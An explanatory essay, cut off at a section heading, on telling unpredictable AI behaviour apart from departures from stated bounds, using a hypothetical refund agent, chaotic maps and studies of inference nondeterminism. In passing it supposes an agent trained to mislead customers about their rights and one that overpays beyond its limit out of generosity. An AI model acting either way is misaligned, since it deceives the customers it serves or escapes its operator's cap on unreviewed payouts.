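# Unpredictable AI behaviour and unstable AI behaviour: how to tell them apart, and why safety assurance depends on it

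## What "unpredictable" and "unstable" mean

An artificial intelligence system is unpredictable to someone who cannot forecast what it will do, and unstable if its behaviour leaves the limits its operators set. People often treat these properties as one, but a system can have either without the other. The distinction matters for *safety assurance*, the work of assembling evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. When a system gives two different answers to the same question, a team learns something about how well it can forecast the system, but it learns something about safety only if one of those answers broke a limit.

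Most of these systems contain a *language model*, a program that computes how probable each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is, given the text so far. Other software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Picking the token by a weighted random draw is called *sampling*. A setting called *temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. If the model gives token *i* the raw score *z*ᵢ, its probability is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. For two tokens whose scores differ by 1, the odds favour the higher-scoring token by about 2.7 to 1 at a temperature of 1 and about 148 to 1 at 0.2.

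The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines an AI *agent* as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals. In an agent built on a language model, some of the model's text consists of commands, such as "look up an order" or "send a payment", that other software carries out. A *run* is one execution of a task or conversation from start to finish.

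### A refund agent

A hypothetical customer-service agent at an online shop can read orders, check a customer's identity and send money. The shop sets three limits on the agent, called its *bounds*. It may refund up to $200 in one conversation, it must complete the identity check before it refunds anything, and it may access only the account of the customer in the conversation.

The shop also has to say where the bounds are supposed to hold. Suppose it claims they hold for customers who are polite, confused, furious or lying, in conversations of up to 60 turns (a turn is one message and its reply). These are the claim's *operating conditions*, and the 60 turns are its *horizon*. A *departure* is an event in which the agent goes outside its bounds.

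### Unpredictable to whom, and about what

Here, a system is unpredictable if an assessor cannot forecast, from the information available, what it will do at a stated level of detail. Whether a system is unpredictable therefore depends on the assessor and the level of detail, and many arguments about whether AI is predictable arise because people have different assessors or levels of detail in mind.

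*Unpredictable* always means unpredictable to a particular assessor or, in the more technical version in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), "relative to a family of predictors with a given budget". An engineer who has the model, the full conversation and the random numbers that the sampler will use can in principle compute the agent's next reply before the customer sees it, but the shop's manager, who has only last month's transcripts, cannot predict the same agent's reply.

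Even an unchanging system can look erratic to an observer who is missing information. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, point out that people tend to attribute unpredictability to systems that keep learning while in use, although "frozen" systems have it too. One of their examples is the recurrent model, whose output depends on an internal state as well as on the input, so the same input can give different outputs at different times. The refund agent's replies similarly depend on the conversation history. That history is different when a customer writes "I want my money back" on turn 2 than on turn 38, so an assessor who sees only that sentence will find the replies harder to forecast than one who sees the whole conversation.

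The level of detail matters at least as much. Suppose a customer reports that a $45 kettle arrived broken, and the agent replies in 100 tokens. If the most likely token has a 70% chance at each step, the chance that the reply follows the most likely path throughout is 0.7¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10¹⁶, so the exact wording is practically impossible to forecast. But the same agent may check the customer's identity and refund exactly $45 in 99 runs out of 100, in which case the payment is easy to forecast.

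Let τ be the complete record of a run, and let *g* be a function that keeps only what the assessor wants to know. For example, *g*(τ) might be the full text, the list of commands, the amount paid, or a yes or no for whether the run stayed inside the bounds. Anyone who can forecast τ can forecast *g*(τ) for every choice of *g* by applying *g* to the forecast. Being able to forecast *g*(τ) is not always enough to forecast τ, because many different records can give the same *g*(τ).

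An observer can fail to predict each step a system takes and still predict the outcome correctly. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, applies "unpredictable" to a system's specific actions. By that measure, the chess computer Deep Blue was unpredictable, even though its developers knew it would play to win. He also cites a result by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by a fixed rule. Some of these are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find their exact future is to run them step by step. Israeli and Goldenfeld nevertheless found that coarser automata could reproduce the large-scale behaviour of such systems without tracking the small-scale details.

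However, a forecast of the outcome helps with safety only if the "outcome" includes everything that the bounds forbid. An assessor may be confident that the conversation will end with a satisfied customer but have no idea whether the money will come from somebody else's account. Yampolskiy argues more generally that many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. The shop does not need to forecast every step, but it needs a *g* that retains the identity check, the amount and the account.

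### Unstable relative to what

Instability means that behaviour leaves its stated bounds, or fails to return to them, under conditions that the system is meant to handle. For the refund agent, with bounds *B*, operating conditions *C* and a horizon of *H* turns, the shop's claim of stability is

P(the run leaves *B* within *H* turns, given *C*) ≤ ε

where ε is the rate of exceptions that the shop tolerates (zero, if it tolerates none). No forecast appears in this expression. It contains a probability, but the claim concerns how often departures happen, and it can be true while nobody has any idea what the agent will write next.

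Each symbol stands for a choice, and a different choice can change whether the same agent counts as stable. An agent whose largest refund is $180 is stable under a $200 limit and unstable under a $150 one. An agent that goes wrong only after turn 40 is stable if the shop caps conversations at 30 turns and unstable if it allows 60. A departure that happens only after an intruder has taken over the shop's payment server lies outside *C* as described above, so it does not refute the claim, though it may do plenty of harm. The shop should settle *C* before anyone tests the agent, because otherwise it can rescue the claim by declaring each departure to be outside the conditions.

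The words about returning apply to bounds that a system can cross briefly without lasting damage. The shop may also require a courteous tone, for example, but accept one curt reply to an abusive customer if the next reply is courteous. An agent that stays curt for the rest of the conversation has not returned within the bound. For payments, the shop has good reason to count the first departure, because the money has already gone.

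### Four refund agents

With both definitions in place, four versions of the refund agent fill the four combinations.

| Agent | What it does | Can an assessor forecast it? | Is it stable over 60 turns? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scripted | Checks identity, refunds the item's price up to $200, uses the same sentences every time | Yes | Yes |
| Varied | Checks identity, then offers a refund, a part refund or a voucher, in new words each time, never above $200 | No | Yes |
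| Forty-turn | Keeps every limit for 40 turns, then refunds whatever sum the customer asks for | Yes | No |
| Erratic | Exceeds $200 in one conversation in 300, with no pattern that anyone has found | No | No |

The forty-turn agent could arise in practice if the shop's software passes the model only the latest 40 turns and the instruction about the $200 limit is in the first one. From turn 41, the model no longer receives the instruction, so it stops applying the limit. An engineer who knows this can predict exactly when the agent will start to overpay. Someone worried about "unreliable AI" might well ask for *consistency*, the degree to which repeated runs of the same task give the same result. This agent scores perfectly on consistency, because it will do the same thing in each of ten tests.

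The overall rate of departures does not distinguish the forty-turn agent from the erratic one. If one conversation in 300 runs past turn 40 with a customer who then asks for more than $200, both agents exceed the limit at the same rate. But they need different remedies. The shop can quickly fix the forty-turn agent by handing every conversation to a human at turn 40. That rule does little for the erratic agent, which can overpay on turn 3.

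A tester may make the opposite mistake with the varied agent. A tester who sends it the same complaint five times gets a $45 refund, a $30 refund, two vouchers and an apology with a refund, and may well file a safety defect. Treating customers in the same position differently may be a real fairness problem, but none of the five runs broke a limit. Lowering the temperature until all five runs agree would make the agent more predictable, but it wouldn't show the team what the agent does on turn 41.

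If an agent's stability has been established, we can predict whether it will stay within its bounds. For example, if the shop has established that an agent departs from them in at most one run in 10,000, a forecast of "inside" will be right at least 9,999 times in 10,000. The varied agent is therefore unpredictable only in finer details. But being able to predict whether an agent will stay within its bounds does not make it stable, since the easy forecast for long conversations with the forty-turn agent is "outside". High accuracy in these forecasts also means little by itself. Someone who says "inside" before every conversation with the erratic agent will be right 299 times in 300 but will miss every departure.

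### Other meanings of "unstable"

None of this vocabulary is standard, and *instability* in particular has several meanings. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, keeps a catalogue of AI risks. Its entry *Instability in foundation model behaviour* uses the word for differences in output when the prompt is the same. In that sense, the varied agent is unstable, while the forty-turn agent is stable if it repeats itself exactly.

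FINOS lists several causes under this heading: random variation in the model, a provider that changes the model without telling its customers, and altered prompts that attackers use to weaken a system's defences. Random variation makes the wording hard to forecast and may have no other effect. An unannounced model change makes earlier tests poor evidence of how the agent behaves now. An attack that gets past the defences can cause a departure. A bank that logs all of these as "instability" will have trouble telling from its log whether the agent broke any limit.

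Standards for neural networks use "stability" in a narrower sense. The formal methods part of *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC, 2023) defines it as the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change. Its running example is an image classifier that should still label a picture of a car as "car" when the picture is rotated by up to five degrees. This definition makes sense where each input has one right label. It fits a refund agent badly, because customers with differently worded complaints should often get different replies, and an agent that paid everybody $500 would count as perfectly stable.

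ISO/IEC (2025) circulated the next part of the series as a draft in December 2025, and it comes closer to what the shop needs. The draft uses *stability* for cases where a system's output should stay unchanged under a disturbance, and *sensitivity* for cases where the output may change within a given limit. The 2023 standard used "sensitivity" for how much the output varies, so the term is not settled even within one series. Both documents also include a property called *reachability*, which is whether an agent can get into a given set of states. If that set contains every state in which the agent has overpaid, skipped the identity check or touched the wrong account, then stability with ε = 0 amounts to saying that the agent cannot reach it within 60 turns under the operating conditions. The draft treats reachability as the version of stability or sensitivity that applies when an agent acts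 in a loop and its inputs form a connected sequence. It warns that statistical tests can miss some of the sequences that lead to the forbidden states.

In an older usage, control engineers call a resting point stable if a system nudged slightly away from it stays nearby, and stable in a stronger sense if the system also returns to it. The textbook example is *x*ₜ₊₁ = *a*·*x*ₜ. When *a* is between −1 and 1, any disturbance dies away. When *a* = 2 and the starting value is 1, the values run 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, growing without limit, so the system is unstable but easy to predict. Mathematicians also call a trajectory unstable when another that starts close to it moves away. In chaos this happens within a bounded region, so a system can be unstable in this sense without ever leaving its limits.

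From here on, *unstable* still means unstable relative to stated bounds, mainly because variation between answers already has its own terms. "Unpredictable" covers the assessor's difficulty, "consistency" covers agreement between repeated runs, and "sensitivity", in its 2023 sense, covers small differences that grow into large ones. If "unstable" also covered variation, there would be no word left for what is wrong with the forty-turn agent. However, a reader who has the FINOS or ISO/IEC definition in mind will expect identical answers from an agent described as "stable", so anyone who reports such a result should state the bounds, the conditions and the horizon with it.

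### Reliability, correctness and good goals

The standards also use several related terms. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* has separate headings for robustness, reliability and predictability, and the TS 5723 vocabulary of trustworthiness (ISO/IEC, 2022) lists reliability, robustness, resilience and safety as separate characteristics.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* paraphrases the ISO/IEC sense of *predictability* as the property that lets stakeholders make reliable assumptions about the outcome. This is compatible with the definition above but leaves the level of detail open. *Robustness*, in the 2025 draft, is the ability to maintain a level of performance under any circumstances. A system can lose robustness and remain stable if its performance falls but its behaviour stays within bounds. For example, if customers started to misspell every other word,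 the refund agent might go from resolving 90% of complaints to resolving half of them and still never overpay.

*Reliability* is the concept closest to stability. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the TS 5723 definition, which is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. The time and conditions correspond to the horizon and operating conditions of a stability claim. Reliability differs because "as required" covers everything the system is for. An agent that crashes in one conversation in ten is unreliable, but it is stable with respect to the three limits if a crash moves no money. The Bureau of Indian Standards cautions in a document on AI reliability that assessing reliability does not determine whether an output is factually correct, fair or safe.

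Stable behaviour can also be wrong. If a customer is owed $50 and the agent refunds $30, the agent has made a mistake but stayed within the bounds. An agent that refuses every refund is perfectly predictable and never breaks any of the shop's three limits, so even together the two properties guarantee little. A stability claim can only be as good as its bounds. To rule out an agent that refuses everyone, the shop has to add a bound, for instance that a customer with a valid claim gets an answer from a human within a day.

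Whether an agent is stable is also separate from whether its goals are good. Suppose training has produced an agent that minimises what the shop pays out by misleading customers about their rights. It counts as stable because it always stays under $200 and the shop's limits don't cover honesty. Now suppose training has made an agent generous, and it refunds $350 to a customer in real hardship whose $350 washing machine never arrived. Many people would call that decent, but it is still a departure. The shop would want to know about it, because the $200 limit was there to cap what the agent could pay out without a person looking at the case.

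## How a system can be unpredictable and still stay within limits

The varied refund agent is hard to forecast and never breaks a limit only because the example was defined that way. For some systems, mathematicians can prove both properties. The proofs come from the theory of *dynamical systems*, which studies what happens when the same rule acts on a state repeatedly. A rule that turns each state into the next in separate steps is a *map*, and the sequence of states from one starting point is a trajectory, or *orbit*.

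### Lorenz's model of convection

Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, asked whether weather forecasts could ever reach far into the future. Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied something much simpler than weather: a layer of fluid heated from below. He described it with three numbers. *X* is the strength of the circulation, *Y* is the temperature difference between rising and sinking currents, and *Z* is how far the temperature profile from bottom to top departs from a straight line. With the constants he chose, they change at the rates

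*X*′ = −10*X* + 10*Y*

*Y*′ = −*XZ* + 28*X* − *Y*

*Z*′ = *XY* − (8/3)*Z*

Nothing in these equations is random, and no solution can grow without limit. Lorenz gives a general argument for this that covers many systems with friction and steady driving. For his three equations, let *Q* be half the squared distance from the point (0, 0, 38). Multiplying out gives

*Q*′ = −10*X*² − *Y*² − (8/3)*Z*(*Z* − 38)

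Only the last term can be positive, and only while *Z* is between 0 and 38. Far enough from the point, *Q*′ is always negative, so the state moves back towards it. Every trajectory therefore ends up inside a certain sphere and stays there.

The behaviour inside that sphere is irregular. In Lorenz's 6,000-step simulation, the fluid circulated in one direction with slowly growing swings until about step 1,650, then began to reverse direction at irregular intervals.

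Lorenz calls a trajectory *stable* if every trajectory that passes close enough to it stays close forever. None of the solutions he found was stable in this sense. He cautions that the evidence, though strong, came from a finite computation and was not a proof.

Lorenz did prove a more general result, which relies on the system being confined. A trajectory that has settled into its long-run behaviour within a bounded region must eventually come back very close to a state it has been in before. If the trajectory were stable, it would then stay close to its own past and almost repeat itself for ever. A settled trajectory that does not do this must therefore be unstable in Lorenz's sense. So confinement does not make such a system easier to forecast, and in this proof it is one of the reasons the forecast fails.

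The convection model is unstable in Lorenz's sense, but if the bound is the sphere, it is stable in the sense that matters to the refund shop. We can know that the state will stay inside the sphere without knowing the details of its motion. Lorenz also noted that the statistics of turbulence are often regular even when the details are not.

### Invariant sets and attractors

The sphere is an example of an *invariant set*, a set of states that a system never leaves once it is inside. For a map *f* and a set *S*, this means that *f*(*x*) is in *S* whenever *x* is in *S*. Since each step from a state in *S* leads to another state in *S*, the system stays in *S* no matter how many steps it takes. The proof doesn't require knowing which state comes next, so it also works for systems that nobody can forecast.

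Control engineers use this idea to design controllers that must respect constraints and to analyse how well they withstand disturbances, as surveyed in Blanchini's *Set invariance in control* (1999). According to *Set Invariance and Constrained Control*, a controller can guarantee its constraints for all time, against disturbances of limited size, if and only if the state lies in a *robust controlled invariant set*. "Controlled" means that from every state in the set, some available action keeps the system in the set. "Robust" means that this action works for any disturbance up to the size limit.

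Such a set is often smaller than the full range the bounds allow. A car heading for a wall at 100 km/h, one metre away, has not hit it yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. Similarly, a refund agent with a $200 limit that has paid out $150, and has another $150 queued that nobody can cancel, is still within its limit but certain to exceed it.

An *attractor* is an invariant set that nearby trajectories also approach. Attraction matters for bounds that a system may cross briefly, such as the shop's rule about courteous tone. Invariance ensures that a courteous agent stays courteous, but a curt agent may stay curt unless the set of courteous states also attracts it. Lorenz's sphere has both properties, since trajectories that start outside it end up inside.

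### A map that is chaotic and never leaves [0, 1]

Lorenz noticed that the height of each peak of *Z* nearly determined the height of the next. He idealised this relation as a map on the numbers between 0 and 1 that doubles *y* if it is below ½ and otherwise replaces it with 2 − 2*y*. A small error in *y* doubles at every step, so after *k* steps it is 2ᵏ times as large. The substitution *x* = sin²(π*y*/2) turns this map into *f*(*x*) = 4*x*(1 − *x*), which is easier to work with here.

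If *x* is between 0 and 1, so is *f*(*x*). Neither *x* nor 1 − *x* is negative, so *f*(*x*) is at least 0, and since 4*x*(1 − *x*) = 1 − (2*x* − 1)², *f*(*x*) is at most 1. The interval [0, 1] is therefore invariant, meaning that an orbit that starts inside it stays inside. However, the interval does not attract orbits from outside. An orbit that starts at −0.01 goes to about −0.04, then −0.17, and keeps falling.

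The *Lyapunov exponent*, λ, measures how quickly small errors grow. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (Jalan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines the largest exponent as the long-run value of (1/*t*) ln(*D*(*t*)/*D*(0)), where *D*(0) is a vanishingly small initial gap between two trajectories and *D*(*t*) is the gap after time *t*. A positive exponent means small errors grow exponentially. For the map 4*x*(1 − *x*), errors double at each step on average, so λ = ln 2, or about 0.69.

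The exponent gives a *prediction horizon*, the number of steps for which a forecast is useful. If the starting value is known to within δ and the assessor can tolerate an error of Δ, setting δ*e*^(λ*n*) equal to Δ gives

*n* ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

With δ = 0.000001 and Δ = 0.1, this comes to ln(100,000)/ln 2 ≈ 16.6, so the forecast fails after about 17 steps. Measuring the starting value 1,000 times more precisely adds only about 10 steps (ln(1,000)/ln 2).

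The formula describes average growth, so individual orbits deviate from it a little. The orbits that start at 0.3 and 0.300001 are at 0.973 and 0.999 after 17 steps. The gap first exceeds 0.1 at step 18, when they are at 0.106 and 0.002, and by step 20 they are at 0.94 and 0.03. Both are still in [0, 1], and the proof shows they always will be.

The gap cannot keep doubling, because two numbers in [0, 1] are never more than 1 apart. Jalan and colleagues point out that in a chaotic system the gap levels off at a value set by the size of the attractor, so a weakly chaotic system with a large attractor can end up with a wider gap than a strongly chaotic one with a small attractor. A large difference between the final states of two runs is therefore weak evidence of how fast they diverged.

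With multiplier 4, a push of 0.001 when *f*(*x*) is 1 takes the map outside its limits. But a chaotic system can also stay within its limits when disturbed. Jalan and colleagues use 3.92 as one of their chaotic settings, and with that multiplier the map's highest value is 0.98. Suppose something adds or subtracts up to 0.01 at every step. From any starting point between 0.028 and 0.99, the next value is at most 0.98 + 0.01 = 0.99. The lowest undisturbed value comes from *x* = 0.99 and is about 0.0388, so it is still above 0.028 after a push. The interval from 0.028 to 0.99 is therefore invariant, even if an opponent chooses the pushes to force the orbit out.

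### Almost the same map, with a way out

Now change the multiplier from 4 to 4.0001. For any *x* in [0, 1], the new map's output differs from the old one's by at most 0.000025, so a comparison of single steps to four decimal places could easily miss the change. But [0, 1] is no longer invariant. The new map can be written as

1.000025 − 4.0001(*x* − ½)²

which is greater than 1 when *x* is within about 0.0025 of ½. An orbit that lands exactly on ½ goes to 1.000025, then to about −0.0001. From there it roughly quadruples at each step, passes −1 seven steps later and never comes back. The first departure is minute, and a monitor with a tolerance of 0.001 would not notice it.

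How long this takes depends on how often the orbit lands in that window. Over a long run of the original map, values near 0 and 1 are more common than values in the middle. *Faster than expected escape for a class of fully chaotic maps* (2012) gives their density as 1/(π√(*x*(1 − *x*))), which is 2/π, or about 0.637, at *x* = ½. The window is 0.005 wide, so an orbit lands in it on about 0.637 × 0.005 = 0.32% of steps. The average wait is the reciprocal, about 314 steps. For a multiplier of 4 + ε, where ε is small, the average wait is about π/√ε steps.

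If each step has a 0.318% chance of landing in the window, the chance of avoiding it for 100 steps is 0.99682¹⁰⁰, or about 73%. A tester who watches 100 steps therefore has about a 27% chance of seeing an escape; otherwise, the record looks just like one from a map that never escapes.

This calculation treats the steps as independent and uses the density from a map with no escape route. *Leaking Chaotic Systems* (Altmann, Portela and Tél, 2012) describes the same estimate for chaotic systems with an added hole. It shows that the estimate is exact only for vanishingly small holes, because a larger hole changes which orbits remain. In the paper's simulation of a ball on a chaotic billiard table with 5% of its edge removed, the estimated escape rate was 0.0277 per unit of time and the observed rate was 0.0300. The window around ½ accounts for only 0.3% of steps, so the error here should be smaller,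 but 314 and 27% are still approximations.

The same dependence on ε appears in the literature on *transient chaos*, which is chaotic behaviour that eventually ends. Jalan and colleagues derive a window whose width is proportional to √ε and an average lifetime proportional to 1/√ε. They do not give the constant π, which comes from the density at ½. Because of the square root, making the excess 100 times smaller, with a multiplier of 4.000001, makes the orbits last only ten times longer, or about 3,142 steps. A 100-step test would then catch an escape about 3% of the time.

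Grebogi, Ott and Yorke (1983) call the sudden change at 4 a *crisis*. The chaotic attractor collides with an unstable orbit, here the fixed point at 0, and stops being an attractor. An assessor who plotted only how irregular the values are would see little difference, because the orbits are about as hard to forecast before the crisis as after it.

The moment of departure can be as hard to predict as the rest of the system's behaviour. *Transient Chaos* (Lai and Tél, 2011) shows two orbits of a two-variable map whose starting points differ by 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. One behaves chaotically for 441 steps and the other for 126, before each settles into a regular cycle. The book also describes an experiment in which the temperature of a loop of heated fluid fluctuated chaotically for nearly 40 minutes, then rather suddenly became almost constant. Across many orbits, however, the share that have not left typically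 falls exponentially after an initial period. An assessor who cannot predict when one orbit will leave may therefore still be able to estimate how many out of 1,000 will have left by step 500.

Lai and Tél point out that finite observation can never rule out this kind of ending, because chaos that looks permanent may turn out to be transient if someone watches for much longer. With a multiplier of 4.0001, a tester needs about 940 steps to have a 95% chance of seeing an escape. But calculating that figure requires knowing the size of the window, and a tester who already knew it would have little need for the test. Someone who has the formula can settle the question by checking whether the multiplier is greater than 4.

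### A predictable system that leaves

By contrast, the map *x* → 1.01*x* is predictable but does not stay within limits. Starting from 0.001, its value after *n* steps is 0.001 × 1.01ⁿ. This exceeds 1 when *n* is greater than ln(1,000)/ln(1.01) ≈ 694.2, so the value first passes 1 at step 695.

Errors grow in this map too, because its Lyapunov exponent is ln(1.01), or about 0.01. By the horizon formula, an initial error of 0.000001 reaches 0.1 after about 1,157 steps, when the value is about 100. The error stays at 0.1% of the value throughout. Even if the starting value is wrong by 1%, the forecast of when the value passes 1 is off by about one step. A positive exponent is therefore not enough to make a system chaotic or hard to forecast. Here it has that effect only when combined with confinement, which folds the separating orbits back over the same region.

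| Map | Can an assessor who knows the start to within 0.000001 forecast step 50? | Does it stay in [0, 1]? | Chance that a 100-step test shows a departure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4*x*(1 − *x*) | No | Yes, always | 0 |
| 4.0001*x*(1 − *x*) | No | No, it leaves after about 314 steps on average | About 27% |
| 1.01*x*, from 0.001 | Yes | No, it leaves at step 695 | 0 |

A tester who ran 100 steps and counted departures from the limits would give the first and third maps the same score, because the third would have reached only about 0.0027, less than 0.3% of its limit of 1. The third map also looks much calmer than the first, so a tester who took irregularity as a warning sign would wrongly trust it. But it is the easiest of the maps to catch by forecasting, since anyone who measures its growth rate can calculate when it will pass 1.

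The second map is harder to assess, because neither observing its irregularity nor forecasting individual values helps. The tester has to run it for long enough to see an escape, or analyse the rule. *Forcing the escape* (2021) describes the lifetimes of such orbits as highly unpredictable even with a multiplier of 4.7, where the window around ½ is much wider and escapes come sooner.

### Where AI systems differ from these maps

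The maps prove that being unpredictable and going outside limits are separate properties. They are less useful for estimating how often an AI agent will go outside its limits.

The state of a map is a number, and two numbers can be arbitrarily close. Two different prompts must differ by at least one token, so the limit that defines the Lyapunov exponent has no direct counterpart for text. The numbers inside a language model can differ by tiny amounts, and rounding can sometimes change which token comes out. A small edit to a prompt can also change its meaning completely. If a customer changes "I want a refund" to "I do not want a refund", a large change in the agent's reply is a sign that the agent is working properly.

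Strictly speaking, no program on a digital computer is chaotic. Lorenz noted that a bounded calculation with a fixed number of digits must eventually repeat, because it has only finitely many states. He thought it safe to ignore this when the number of states far exceeds the number of steps anyone will run.

A bigger difference is that the refund agent uses random sampling. Two runs of 4*x*(1 − *x*) from exactly the same start stay identical for ever, but two runs of the agent can diverge at the first token. Measuring the prompt more precisely won't extend the forecast unless the assessor also has the sampler's random numbers. Sampling also makes strict invariance hard to achieve with the model alone. The formula for token probabilities gives every token a chance above zero, so unless the sampler discards unlikely tokens, the model has some chance, however small, of writing a command to refund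 $500. The shop can either tolerate a small rate of exceptions or have other software refuse the command.

The maps also run without any input, whereas customers write to the agent at every turn. The figure of 314 steps assumes that the orbit wanders into the window by chance. Somebody who could choose the starting value would choose ½, and the orbit would leave the interval after one step. A customer who wants more than $200 may search for the equivalent in the agent's instructions, and an average over ordinary conversations is a poor guide to how long that search will take. The closest parallel is the map with multiplier 3.92, where the orbit stays in the interval under any sequence of pushes up to a stated size, but there is no obvious way to assign a size to a persuasive message.

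Finally, the equation itself keeps the map within [0, 1], whereas the shop chose its $200 limit. A better comparison for the shop's limits, quoted by Altmann and colleagues, is a small hole cut in a billiard table. The ball moves as it did before, and whether it falls through depends on where the hole is and how big it is. Similarly, the map 4*x*(1 − *x*) never exceeds 1, but if the limit is set at 0.99, the density given earlier implies that the map will exceed it on about 6% of steps. A language model can produce "refund $190" and "refund $210" equally fluently, and $200 is a boundary for it only if training, instructions or other software make it one.

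## Why language models are hard to predict in detail, and how this is measured

A language model may give different answers to the same request. Random sampling is one cause, but answers can vary even when an operator turns sampling off, because the computer does not always round its sums in the same way. Customers also word the same request differently, and on a long task each choice an agent makes affects the choices it faces next. These factors make an agent's behaviour harder to forecast in detail, but they don't show whether the refund agent will pay out more than $200.

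### Random sampling

Sampling makes single tokens hard to predict, but an engineer who can read the probabilities can accurately predict how often a token will come up over many draws. A token with a 70% chance should come up about 700 times in 1,000 draws, and a total below 650 or above 750 would be very unlikely.

An operator can remove the random draw by setting the temperature to 0. The sampling formula divides by the temperature, so software treats 0 as a special case and always takes the highest-scoring token. The same prompt should then produce the same text every time, but in practice it often doesn't.

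### Arithmetic that changes with server load

Language models mostly use *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, because rounding the first sum removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. In another example from the post, adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals.

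A model's answers can vary because the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers changes with the number of requests the server handles together. Servers group requests into batches, and the software divides up the sums differently for small and large batches. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Another common explanation is that the processor carries out many additions at once, in an order that depends on which part of the chip finishes first. Thinking Machines rejects this for models in ordinary use, because no step in the calculation that turns a text into token scores depends on which part finishes first. The same matrix multiplication gives exactly the same result 1,000 times in a row. The operator could in principle record every request and get the same outputs by replaying the same batches, but the customer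 cannot.

The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at a temperature of 0. It got 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

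An assessor who always guessed the most common text would have been right 7.8% of the time, but would always have been right if asked only to name the city, since Queens is part of New York City.

The company then rewrote the software so that it adds in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten software is slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the best version of the new one. The rewrite also doesn't guarantee the same answer on a different graphics processor or software version.

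Identical answers help the refund shop because an engineer can replay a bad conversation to find out what went wrong. But as with the forty-turn agent, perfect consistency is not evidence that the shop's agent stays within its limits.

### How a rounding error can change a word

Rounding errors are very small, so it isn't obvious how they could change an answer. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) tracked what happens to tiny disturbances inside two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They used prompts from TruthfulQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

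A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. The researchers moved the embedding a small distance ε in a chosen direction *v*. They then measured how far this moved the model's final internal representation, the list of numbers from which it calculates the token scores. If *x* is the embedding, *f*(*x*) is the final representation and ‖ ‖ means length, the sensitivity is

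*D*(ε, *v*) = ‖*f*(*x* + ε*v*) − *f*(*x*)‖ / ε

The results fall into three regimes, depending on the size of the disturbance:

- In the *constant* regime, the disturbance is so small that rounding removes it, and the output does not change at all.
- In the *chaotic* regime, the disturbance survives the first rounding, and rounding errors in later layers dominate what happens to it.
- In the *signal-dominated* regime, the disturbance is large enough to outweigh the rounding errors, and the output responds roughly as calculus predicts.

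With ε = 0.1, some directions had much more effect than others, as expected. With ε = 10⁻¹⁰, directions that should have had very different effects had almost the same effect. More precise number formats moved the boundaries between the regimes to smaller disturbances but did not remove them.

In another experiment, Islam and colleagues increased ε in tiny steps and calculated the sensitivity of each step. They also recorded the *drift*, the distance between the representation and its starting point, and the *margin*, the gap between the two highest token scores.

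| Model and prompts | Mean sensitivity | Median sensitivity | Largest drift | Mean margin | Smallest margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS, AdvBench | 676,000 | 0 | 0.000292 | 0.6196 | 0.6196 |
| GPT-OSS, TruthfulQA | 263,000 | 0 | 0.000343 | 0.9767 | 0.9767 |
| Llama, AdvBench | 3,780,000 | 0 | 0.000102 | 0.6175 | 0.6175 |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 8,840,000 | 0 | 0.0146 | 0.5351 | 0.5035 |

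The mean sensitivity can be in the millions while the drift is only 0.0001 because the output stays exactly the same for most steps and occasionally jumps. Suppose a sweep has 1,000 steps of 10⁻¹² each, and the output changes only once, by 0.0001. The sensitivity of that step is 0.0001/10⁻¹², or 100 million, and it is 0 for the other 999. The mean is then 100,000, the median is 0 and the largest drift is 0.0001. The mean is so large because the whole sweep covers a distance of only a billionth.

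Such a figure can't be multiplied by an ordinary change in the input to predict the change in the output. A sensitivity of 100,000 does not mean that a disturbance of 0.1 would move the output by 10,000, because a disturbance of that size falls in the signal-dominated regime. For one prompt, the researchers used calculus to find a maximum possible amplification of about 615, but a single measurement gave more than 900. When they averaged 100 measurements with a little random noise added, the figure settled near 600. Much of the excess in the single measurement was rounding noise.

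In three of the four rows, the smallest margin equals the mean margin to four decimal places, so the sweeps also hardly affected the top token's lead. A jump of 0.0001 is unlikely to change the next word when the lead is 0.6.

A tiny disturbance can change the word a model produces when the top two tokens are almost tied. Islam and colleagues adjusted the embedding for "The capital of France is" until two tokens had nearly equal scores, then tested a fine grid of points around it, with disturbances no larger than 10⁻⁸. The highest-scoring token differed in about 16% of pairs of neighbouring points, and the areas where each token scored highest were split into about 800 separate patches.

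Such a tie can occur at many points in a long answer. If rounding could decide one token in 200 (an invented figure), an answer of 1,000 tokens would contain five such tokens on average, and fewer than 1% of answers of that length would contain none.

The study used only ten prompts per dataset for GPT-OSS, against 100 for Llama. It also suggests that rounding explains the failure rates of 23% to 31% that other researchers have reported in systems where several agents work together, but it includes no experiment on such systems. Agents that misunderstand each other could fail just as often on perfectly reproducible hardware.

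### What happens after the first different token

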